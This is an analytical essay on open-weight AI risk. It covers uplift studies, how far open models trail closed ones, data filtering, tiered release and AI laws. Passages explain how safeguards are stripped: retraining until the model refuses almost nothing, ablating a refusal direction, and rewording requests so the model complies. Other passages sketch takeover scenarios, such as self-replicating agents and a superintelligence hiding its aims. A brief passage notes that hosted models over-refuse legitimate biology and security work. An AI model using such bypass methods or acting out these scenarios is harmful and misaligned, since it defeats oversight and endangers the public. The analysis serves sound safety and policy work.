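The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists. It is much weaker evidence about newer models, or about people who already have some training. Hong and colleagues contrast their result with studies in which AI made trained researchers faster, and suggest that experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that developers often leave such assumptions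 about the attacker unstated, and wants them to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A disaffected biologist with a year to spare differs from Hong's students on almost all of these, and published results for novices cannot rule out that such a person would gain a great deal from AI.

### Retraining gpt-oss as an attacker would

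Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the attacker they imagined, who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, until it refused almost none. Then they trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles.

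The biology version of gpt-oss improved substantially, mostly because it had stopped refusing and could search the web. It beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 on only one of the company's own tests, by a single point, and did worse on the rest. It also fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved, and in simulated computer networks neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack without hints.

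According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This was a reasonable argument for publishing gpt-oss, but it could not stay valid for long. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted model, as High in biology. Its researchers warned that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued, and that a series of releases could reach it without any single large step.

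### How far open models trail

The first premise therefore depends partly on how soon open models catch up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap in July 2026 by matching each open model with closed models that did about equally well and counting the months between their releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, and one from nearly seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

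Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports one from its own tests in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a general estimate based on outside data, and Zhang cites an older one by the research institute Epoch AI.

| Source | What it covers | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
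| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, trends report | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Zhang | General ability | 6 to 12 months |

A gap measured this way is the age of the closed models that an open model has just matched. It does not show how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate could not predict when open models would make similar jumps.

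Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, gave Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July, 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 turned none of these flaws into attacks that could take over the target, while the most capable American models did so with an average of 20.

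The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small and poorly defended networks by itself once it was inside them. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Kimi K3 would do worse against a well-run bank.

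GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back for two weeks, followed a few weeks later. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it was closing in on the leading American models. The gap in hacking ability therefore varies a great deal between open models, and defenders have to plan for the most capable one.

There is less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology as well as hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which came out five months after OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High. If ability in biology keeps pace with overall ability, open models have probably passed the level that OpenAI treated as High. However, "High" is OpenAI's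 own judgement about the risk, and no experiment with novices has confirmed it.

### Who would try

Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group with AI could do far more harm. The attack shows that some organised groups are willing to kill strangers at random. It is weaker evidence of how well such a group would do with a biological weapon, since a chemical does not spread from one victim to the next.

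Alexander points out that the median biological attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. This is reassuring if the reason is that very few people want to cause a pandemic, because AI will not change that. But if people have tried and failed because they lacked the skill, AI could remove that obstacle.

Small increases in skill can matter when the harm is very large. In an invented example, ten groups try to start a pandemic over a decade, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, so the total risk is about 1%. If AI raises each group's chance by 40%, the figure Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, the risk becomes 1.4%. If AI also doubles the number of groups that try, it becomes 2.8%. If the pandemic would kill ten million people, that increase of 1.8 percentage points means 180,000 more expected deaths. But if each group started with a chance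 of 1 in a million, there would be only 180 more. Nobody knows the starting chance, and it can't be determined from an experiment that measures relative improvement.

The second premise is easier to accept for hacking, since criminals and states already attack computers every day. But most of them want money or information, and a criminal who makes money from ransoms has little reason to destroy the power grid.

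### Safeguards after release

The third premise has the strongest evidence of the five. OpenAI almost eliminated gpt-oss's refusals without making it less capable. AISI did not need to retrain DeepSeek's V4-Pro, because the model refused only some tasks and complied when the testers repeated them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks the two institutes set.

SaferAI reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was given, while CAISI found that the model refused most malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a well-known trick to get round its safety training. The difference is probably in the wording. CAISI's requests stated a criminal purpose, and when CAISI instead asked for a working attack without saying why, the model never refused. CAISI also left the model's safety training in place, so it describes its results as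 a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Hosted models can be far more restrictive. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some systems with several layers of protection have taken tens of thousands of attempts to break. This strictness also hinders honest users. Alexander complains that one of Anthropic's newer models tends to stop helping when he asks it about biology, and Opus 4.7 might likewise refuse a security researcher who needed it for legitimate work.

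### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Retraining can undo a model's refusals because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model learns less of it. A user would then have to train the model on a large body of specialised science, which is much harder than training it to stop refusing.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a successful attempt by O'Brien and colleagues to filter a model's training data. Their multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. It greatly reduced the model's knowledge of biological threats, and the effect lasted through some later retraining. But the filter also removed many harmless documents, so the model lost some useful knowledge too.

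OpenAI had less success. It cut several sets of biological training data for gpt-oss by about half and compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that had learned from the full amount. The two did about equally well in biology. A model can learn a subject from half the material if the remaining half contains the same information, so partial filtering may achieve very little. Filtering is also less effective when a model can search the web, since it can look up some of what it never learned. OpenAI found that browsing was one of the main reasons its retrained model improved.

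Filtering is harder still for hacking. A developer could leave much of virology out of the training data and still have a good general assistant, but a model needs to understand software flaws to write secure code. It is unclear how far filtering can remove attack skills without also removing the defensive skills that depend on the same knowledge.

Kimi K3 may be an accidental test of this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* discusses a White House adviser's accusation that Moonshot trained the model on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of attacks. This could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly at building attacks. If so, missing data can limit a model's hacking skills even when it programs well. But Moonshot has not confirmed the accusation,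 and building attacks may be one of the last skills models learn. Z.ai's rapid progress with GLM-5.3 also suggests that a developer who wants these skills can add them.

Filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard against biological misuse of an open model, provided that the developer removes nearly all the relevant material and tests whether retraining can restore the missing knowledge. Filtering offers much less protection against people using the model for hacking.

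### Copies that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and could encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss in the same way, because users have their own copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Hendrycks and colleagues call such weights "irreversibly proliferated", a phrase they also use for a published recipe for a biological weapon.

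The cost of hardware limits this less than it used to. AISI calculated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, versus about $85 for the older closed models in its comparison. A criminal who wanted privacy would have to rent or buy hardware, which would cost more but not enough to deter a serious group.

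The permanence of an open release is also more dangerous in biology than in hacking. A model that is good at finding flaws in the software of 2026 becomes less useful as companies fix those flaws and replace old systems, while one that can explain how to make a known virus will be just as useful in ten years.

Mistakes in testing are also more serious when a release can't be reversed. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosted that model, so it could tighten the safeguards if it learned more. The same uncertainty would be a much stronger reason not to release a model's weights.

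However, if a rival publishes an equivalent model within a few months, a company that withholds its own delays public access only until then. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, including China, to work. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since China has as much reason to fear a pandemic as anyone. Until there is such an agreement, the case for a single developer withholding its model depends on what defenders can do during the delay.

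### Patches and vaccines

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a rule for the fifth premise. A technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. Both sides could accept this rule and still disagree about which kind of technology AI is.

In hacking, whether a tool that finds software flaws helps attackers or defenders more depends on the target. Companies update browsers such as Chrome so often that defenders may well gain more. Attackers have the advantage against power and water systems, which often go years without updates, sometimes because the software's maker has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack that makes large numbers of digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes. The surges could burn out transformers, some of which take years to replace. Zhang cites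 an early poll of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage in hacking overall, at least in the short term.

Amodei thinks attackers may have a larger advantage in biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He expects defence to take years even if all goes well, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. A vaccine maker using the same AI model as the attacker would still have to run trials, build factories and persuade people to get vaccinated.

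Amodei presents this as a worry that testing should settle, and the part about widely available materials is the most doubtful. If an attacker still needs synthetic DNA, screening orders may stop him. Hong and colleagues also found that most novices failed to make even a harmless virus in a fully stocked laboratory. Only an attacker who has got past these obstacles would have the advantage Amodei describes, but for him it is probably real, because many viruses known for decades still have no cure.

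This difference affects how useful a delay would be. AISI describes the gap of four to seven months as time for defenders to use the best hosted models before attackers get something similar without the safeguards. That is long enough to fix many software flaws, though not those in an old water plant. It is far too short to develop, make and distribute vaccines against threats that nobody has identified yet. A developer worried about hacking can reasonably delay a release and then go ahead, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models that are best at hacking. If a model would really help someone cause a pandemic, a delay of a few weeks or months would achieve almost nothing, and the developer would have to filter out the dangerous knowledge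 or withhold the weights.

### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander thinks open weights probably can't last, but he opposes fighting them now. He belongs to the community that worries most about AI takeover, and his objection is based on how governments behave, not on doubt about catastrophe. In the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the hacking of Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026, he sees the same pattern of people resenting even the smallest burden of preparing for a disaster, then demanding drastic action once one has begun. He therefore thinks campaigners should use their limited influence to push for early action only where waiting for the first warning would be too late.

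By this test, AI takeover deserves early action. A superintelligent system that meant to seize power would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years. The test does not justify early action against hacking with open models. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, but Alexander expects governments to panic and ban open weights long before the internet collapses.

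He finds bioterrorism more frightening but reaches the same conclusion. Agents such as anthrax and ricin do not spread from person to person, and most attackers are incompetent. AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax attack by post might then kill two people instead of one, and governments would act at once. He thinks a campaign against open weights would use up all the influence of people worried about AI and would still fail, because the companies that support open weights are powerful and convinced they are right. He also values open models because they let people own their AI instead of renting it on a company's terms. He admits that accepting some deaths and huge losses sounds callous.

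Alexander raises what he considers the best counterargument to his own argument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one after AI can make them twice as deadly but before it can make them a thousand times as deadly. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should alarm people enough.

The chance of getting a warning depends heavily on how fast AI's effect grows. As an invented example, suppose an average of one group a year attempts a biological attack, at random times. Going from a twofold to a thousandfold increase takes about nine doublings. If AI's effect doubles every four months, that growth takes three years, and the chance that no attack gives a warning is only about 5%. If it doubles every month, the growth takes nine months and the chance of no warning rises to about 47%.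 Even if an attack occurs, the warning may not be clear, because investigators might never learn that AI had helped an attacker who ran an open model on his own computer.

The ban Alexander proposes after a first attack could not recall models already in circulation, but it could prevent the release of more capable ones. If the models available by then only doubled an attacker's effectiveness, people would have to live with that doubling rather than a thousandfold increase. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss give this some support, because even expert retraining did not take the model far beyond what other systems could already do.

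A more serious problem is that biological attacks may not get worse gradually. Mailing anthrax and engineering a contagious virus are different projects, and a failed or minor anthrax attack would not necessarily come before a successful attack with a virus. The first successful release of a contagious virus could be the catastrophe. Alexander's argument is therefore convincing for most hacking, where attacks are frequent and victims can usually recover, but much weaker for models that could help with a pandemic. Pursuing a narrow rule, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose for expert-level virology, would also use up far less influence than campaigning against open weights in general.

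### Loss of control

All five premises are about people who misuse a model. Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, depends much less on whether the weights are public. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways loss of control could happen.

In the first scenario, companies and armies come to rely on AI so heavily that they can't do without it. This could happen with hosted models as easily as with open ones. In the second, AI takes over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system, each working at 100 times human speed, and think that even a tenfold acceleration overall would compress a decade of progress into a year. Only an organisation with enormous data centres could attempt this, so the danger would arise first inside the leading companies or a government project.

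Open weights matter most in the third case, where somebody deliberately tells a capable system to survive and spread. People have already tried this with an agent called ChaosGPT, which achieved nothing. A stronger agent might steal money to rent computers and copy itself from one data centre to another. If it ran on an open model, no developer could cut off its access. This could go wrong even if the person responsible was only reckless, and reckless people are much more common than people who intend mass murder.

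Alexander thinks even this danger is limited. The best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. If the closed models' developers have learned to control them, those models can help people prepare for what a badly controlled open model might do. If the developers have not, the closed models are the more urgent problem. In 2016 he objected to OpenAI's original plan to share its work openly, because he assumed anyone with the algorithms could compete with the best laboratories. He worries less now because building a leading model takes vast computing power, which a downloaded copy does not provide.

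Open models can also help prevent loss of control. After DeepSeek published R1 in 2025, outside researchers could study the inner workings of a model close to the best available. Someone who mainly fears takeover therefore has reasons both for and against publishing weights, and should be more concerned about what the leading companies do with their models before outsiders can use them than about publication. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that governments racing for superintelligence would accept a risk of more than 10%. A government could take that risk without ever publishing its model's weights.

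## What developers should test and disclose on each view

Transparency (whether outsiders can learn about a model) is separate from access (whether they can get hold of it). A company racing to build superintelligence could keep its weights private and also tell nobody what its models can do, but an open-weight model may well be less transparent than a closed one. Özcan and colleagues point out that when Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in 2025, it gave no public assessment of the model against its own safety framework. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private but publishes long reports on its tests, including the admission that it could not rule out Opus 4.6 helping a state weapons programme.

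*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into seven components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), records of how the system runs, and the people who build it. A developer can be open about any of these without being open about the rest. The records deserve more attention than they usually get, because publishing weights makes a model easier to examine but its use harder to observe.

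### Six things a developer can disclose

| Item | Why it matters if harm is mundane | Why it matters if harm could be catastrophic | What the catastrophic view would withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Competition, privacy and local adaptation | Outside research on how to control models | The weights of any model with dangerous abilities |
| Training data | Finding bias, private records and abusive images | Checking that dangerous science was left out | The dangerous documents, and any list of them |
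| Test results | Error rates for particular groups and uses | Warning that a dangerous ability is close | Test questions, answers and the methods that drew out the worst output |
| Incidents | Learning which harms recur and who suffers | Learning from near misses | Details of an attack that still works |
| Safety plans | Holding a company to its promises | Knowing when a company would stop | Very little |
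| Security measures | Protecting customers' data | Judging whether a thief could steal the weights | The layout of the defences |

The two views agree most about disclosing incidents and safety plans, which is useful to almost everyone and gives an attacker little, and they disagree most about releasing weights. A single disclosure about training data can be both useful and hazardous. For example, a list of the virology papers that a developer filtered out would let outsiders check the filter, but it would also show anyone who wanted to restore that knowledge to the model which papers to use.

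Someone who expects mundane harm should probably press developers hardest to disclose incidents and records of use. Narayanan and Kapoor see a problem in regulating social media, which is proving that a product caused a particular harm. The companies' records might have solved that problem, but published weights would not have.

### Bostrom on openness and racing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom asked which kinds of openness would be good for the world, considering source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought more openness would mostly help in the short run, because more people could use what already existed. He worried most about the period just before somebody builds a very advanced AI.

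Bostrom concluded that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race between AI laboratories tighter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading laboratory is two years ahead and needs an extra year to make its system safe. It can spend that year and still finish first. If laboratories share their code and methods until the lead shrinks to three months, taking the extra year could let a less careful rival win. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals, by contrast, was plausibly good in both the short and the long run.

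Bostrom wrote before companies began publishing the weights of large language models, and weights do not fit neatly into his categories. They give a rival a finished model, but not the data centres needed to build the next one. A detailed report on how a laboratory trained its model might do more to narrow its lead. On the catastrophic view, a developer worried about terrorists should therefore withhold the weights first, while one worried about a race may need to start with the training methods. Bostrom also recognised that openness makes it less likely that a single group will monopolise advanced AI, so a long lead is dangerous too.

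### When publication helps attackers more

Computer security has a strong tradition of publishing flaws. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined whether AI researchers should follow it in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argued that the effect of publication depends on several factors, which can be put as questions:

- Would attackers have got the knowledge anyway?
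- Can attackers understand it and put it to use?
- Will publication lead more people to work on a defence?
- Does an effective defence exist?
- How easily can that defence reach everyone who needs it?

The answers to these questions often favor disclosing a software flaw, because an attacker might have found it alone, the maker can write a patch, and an automatic update can deliver the patch to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI research may be different, because the weakness it exposes may lie in people or institutions. A software update can't stop voters from believing a fake video, for example.

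The answers also depend on how a developer has released its model. If a researcher finds a prompt that gets past a hosted model's filters, the developer can fix the problem for every user, and the researcher can then publish. If the prompt works on an open-weight model, attackers can keep the vulnerable version forever. But publishing it may still do little harm, because attackers can already remove the safeguards by retraining. Publishing a set of training examples that restored the biology knowledge a developer had filtered out would be much worse. Few attackers could assemble such a set themselves, but attackers could use a published one immediately, and no patch would reach the copies of the model they already had.

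Shevlane and Dafoe's questions come with no guidance on how much weight each answer should get, and a company could avoid publishing an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous. A reasonable safeguard is to show the full result to outside experts with the right clearance, who can check that the public summary is fair.

### What researchers can do with the weights

A hosted model takes in text and returns text. Someone who has the weights can also record the numbers that pass through the model in between, change them and see what happens. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues did this with 13 open chat models. They gave each model harmful and harmless requests, averaged its internal activity for each group, and took the difference. This gave them a pattern, r, that was strong when the model was about to refuse. They then removed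 the pattern from the model's activity, x, as it worked:

**x′ = x − (r · x) r**

Here r has a length of 1, and r · x measures how much of the pattern is present. Removing the pattern made the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Outsiders could not have done this experiment through an ordinary hosted service. The experiment helped explain why safety training is so fragile, but it also gave anyone with an open model a way to switch off refusals without retraining.

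Open weights also let another team repeat an experiment years later, because a downloaded model stays the same, while a company may update or retire a hosted one. As Tse and colleagues note, researchers can simulate an attacker with the tools a real attacker would use. They can ask dangerous questions without a company closing their account. But they still need the training data to trace a bias to its source.

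A developer could give selected auditors most of these abilities without publishing anything. This would be enough to check one model before release. It is less satisfactory for research in general, because the developer chooses the auditors, can end their access, and is unlikely to choose a university in a poor country.

### Different tests for different harms

Mundane harm often depends on the setting. A model that summarises medical notes well in English may do so badly in Portuguese, and a hiring tool may be unfair to some groups of applicants. The developer can test for some of this, but the hospital or employer has to test the finished product on its own patients or applicants. For an image generator, the developer can check how few photographs a user needs to copy a real person's face.

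On the catastrophic view, the developer of an open-weight model has to test what an attacker could turn it into. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists many ways to alter a model besides retraining, such as merging it with another model or deleting some of its weights. Most developers had not reported any such tests when the paper came out in March 2026. The paper identifies only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results of hostile retraining before release.

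It is also easy to overstate how long safeguards last. Developers of tamper-resistant training often report that it survives thousands of hostile examples, but when other researchers attack it, the best methods fail after several hundred steps of retraining. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer should therefore report how much time and money it takes to break its safeguards, because an attacker would care about those.

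A model may also behave better because it can tell it is being tested. Tse and colleagues accept that this makes tests before release harder to trust. They want developers to repeat the affected tests after any change to the training data, the model's design, the tools it can use or the way it is released. The last of these matters for open weights because a test of a hosted model with its filters on is weak evidence of how the same model will behave once anyone can download it.

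### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues wrote *Beyond the Binary* in July 2025 and posted it again in February 2026. They propose that developers should open a model only as far as they can show to be safe. In practice, this would work roughly as follows:

1. Government AI institutes work with specialists in fields such as biology and power grids to describe specific threats, and agree on tests and thresholds for each.
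2. The developer tests its model and could set out the results as a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about safety to evidence.
3. If the model stays below the thresholds, the developer can publish the weights. They expect this to be appropriate for most systems.
4. If the model exceeds a threshold but would be valuable to science, only verified researchers can download it. Others may be able to use it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can experiment without holding the weights.
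5. If no form of release is safe, the developer does not release the model.

Their precedent for verified downloads is UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to health data. The comparison makes the scheme look safer than it is, because if one of a thousand approved laboratories leaked the weights, everyone could have the model permanently. For a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, a sandbox is much better than verified downloads.

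A tiered system also needs most leading developers to take part, because one developer can publish a model roughly like one that another thinks it must guard. In 2025, for example, Anthropic flagged weapons risks in Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons risks, so the results do not prove that R1 was as dangerous.

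Two technical schemes would let developers share a model while keeping some control over its use, but neither is ready to replace staged release. In split deployment, some layers of the model run on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server, so the developer can still cut off access. This is slow because the computers must exchange data for every word the model produces, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that attackers can fairly easily reconstruct the missing portion if it is small. The other scheme is to publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only with inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while leading models have many billions.

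### The November 2026 framework, step by step

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 is more detailed about what a single developer should do. Tse and colleagues divide the work into six stages:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer considers both misuse and accidents. One kind of accident occurs when a flaw in a popular model spreads to the many products people have built on it.
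2. **Set thresholds.** The developer considers where people will use the model, who might attack with it, what they could make it do, and how much harm society could absorb. The possible attackers range from ordinary users to groups with resources like the developer's own.
3. **Analyse the risk.** Before training, the developer estimates how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, a gap that tends to grow with the size of the model. Before release it attacks its own model and compares the result with what is already available. Afterwards it watches public copies, and looks at how people misuse similar hosted models.
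4. **Decide.** A green model may go out with full weights. A yellow one needs stronger safeguards and a restricted or staged release. The developer suspends the release of a red one.
5. **Reduce the risk.** Most of this has to happen before release, starting with filtering the training data. Websites that host models can check who downloads them.
6. **Assign responsibility.** The developer, the people who adapt the model, the websites that host it and the companies that use it each need their own procedures.

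Many risk estimates do not account for the fact that an ordinary user does not need to know how to remove safeguards, because a skilled team can do it once and upload the altered model for everyone. In the second stage, the developer should therefore assume that any user might obtain a model altered by the most capable attacker willing to share it.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the first stage because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk more than a hosted release does. They still keep loss-of-control red lines from an earlier framework, which is sensible, since a model can be dangerous for reasons other than openness. Their framework covers only general-purpose models near the frontier, so it would do little about the image generators behind most fake intimate images. They write warmly about openness, but the framework mainly addresses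 catastrophic risk.

The framework's main weakness is the decision in stage four. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" rather than a formula for combining the four considerations from stage two. Two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer under commercial pressure could convince itself that a red-zone model belongs in another zone. Tse and colleagues also recommend outside audits for the most capable releases, but nobody outside the company has the power to stop a release.

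### If the results are bad

Narayanan and Kapoor, Brooks, and Amodei disagree about open weights, but all three positions allow for testing. They differ on what should happen when a model does badly in those tests. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat a compulsory block on release as an extraordinary intervention, and Brooks would usually let the developer publish anyway. Amodei's concern that release is irreversible makes sense only if a bad result can stop the release.

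The dispute is partly about how often tests are wrong. In an invented example, 2 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average it flags 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so only about 16% of the flagged models are dangerous. Someone who expects mundane harm would see a rule that blocks nearly ten useful models to stop about two dangerous ones, while someone who fears a pandemic might think that well worth it.

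Now suppose a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, checks the flagged models. About 62% of those that fail both are dangerous, and the number of safe models blocked falls from nearly ten to about one. But the two tests together miss about 19% of dangerous models instead of 10%. In practice the tests would share some weaknesses, so the second would help less than this. Still, it makes sense for one bad result to pause a release automatically and for a permanent block to require independent confirmation. A short pause is long enough to prevent an obvious mistake, and someone with a mundane view could accept it much more easily than a ban.

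### What the laws count as harm

| Arrangement | Harm it is mainly about | Treatment of open weights | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic | Same duties as closed models | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic | Same duties as closed models | None after amendments |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Both | Partial exemption, lost by the most capable models | Yes |
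| US federal framework of August 2026 | Threats to national security | Excluded | None, as it is voluntary |

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, which include publishing a safety framework and summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk when they release a model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

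The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also have one of a few causes, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The threshold is far below a tenth of humanity, but the definition still reflects the catastrophic view. The 3 million sexualised images that Grok was estimated to have made would probably not count, even if they hurt many people. Slow damage to public trust would not count either, because it does not happen in one incident. The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in similar form elsewhere, which builds a version of marginal risk into the definition.

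SB 53 lets companies redact parts of their disclosures to protect public safety or security, as people who hold the catastrophic view would want. But a developer that found its model dangerous could still publish the weights if it disclosed its assessment and followed its own framework. If it broke the framework, it could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which would not deter a company that expected to earn far more from the release.

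In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill stricter than California's law. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after securing changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. From 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less than in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

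### Europe's partial exemption

The EU AI Act combines the two views. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, which mostly helps with mundane problems. Developers must normally also prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They are exempt from this second duty if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use. A licence that allows only research does not qualify.

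A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its developer must then test it, try to break its safeguards, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whether or not the weights are public. Under the Act, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is a strong power over hosted models but works on an open model only before its weights are released.

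Nobel and colleagues criticise the Act for favouring open models without requiring transparency about their data. This is a little harsh, because open developers still have to publish a summary of the data, but outsiders can't use a summary to search the data for abusive images or private records.

Changes after release create another gap. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who substantially alters a model becomes legally responsible for the new version. For the alteration to count as substantial, the Commission's guidelines suggest a rough threshold of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who makes the most dangerous change to a model may never reach the threshold.

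### Federal testing in the United States

In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House finished the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so most of what is known about it comes from unnamed people officials had briefed.

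Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, though it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the company must limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

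The White House told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face these tests, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. One possible reason is that a voluntary scheme depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) thought China had no interest in it. Officials are separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models. They also told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

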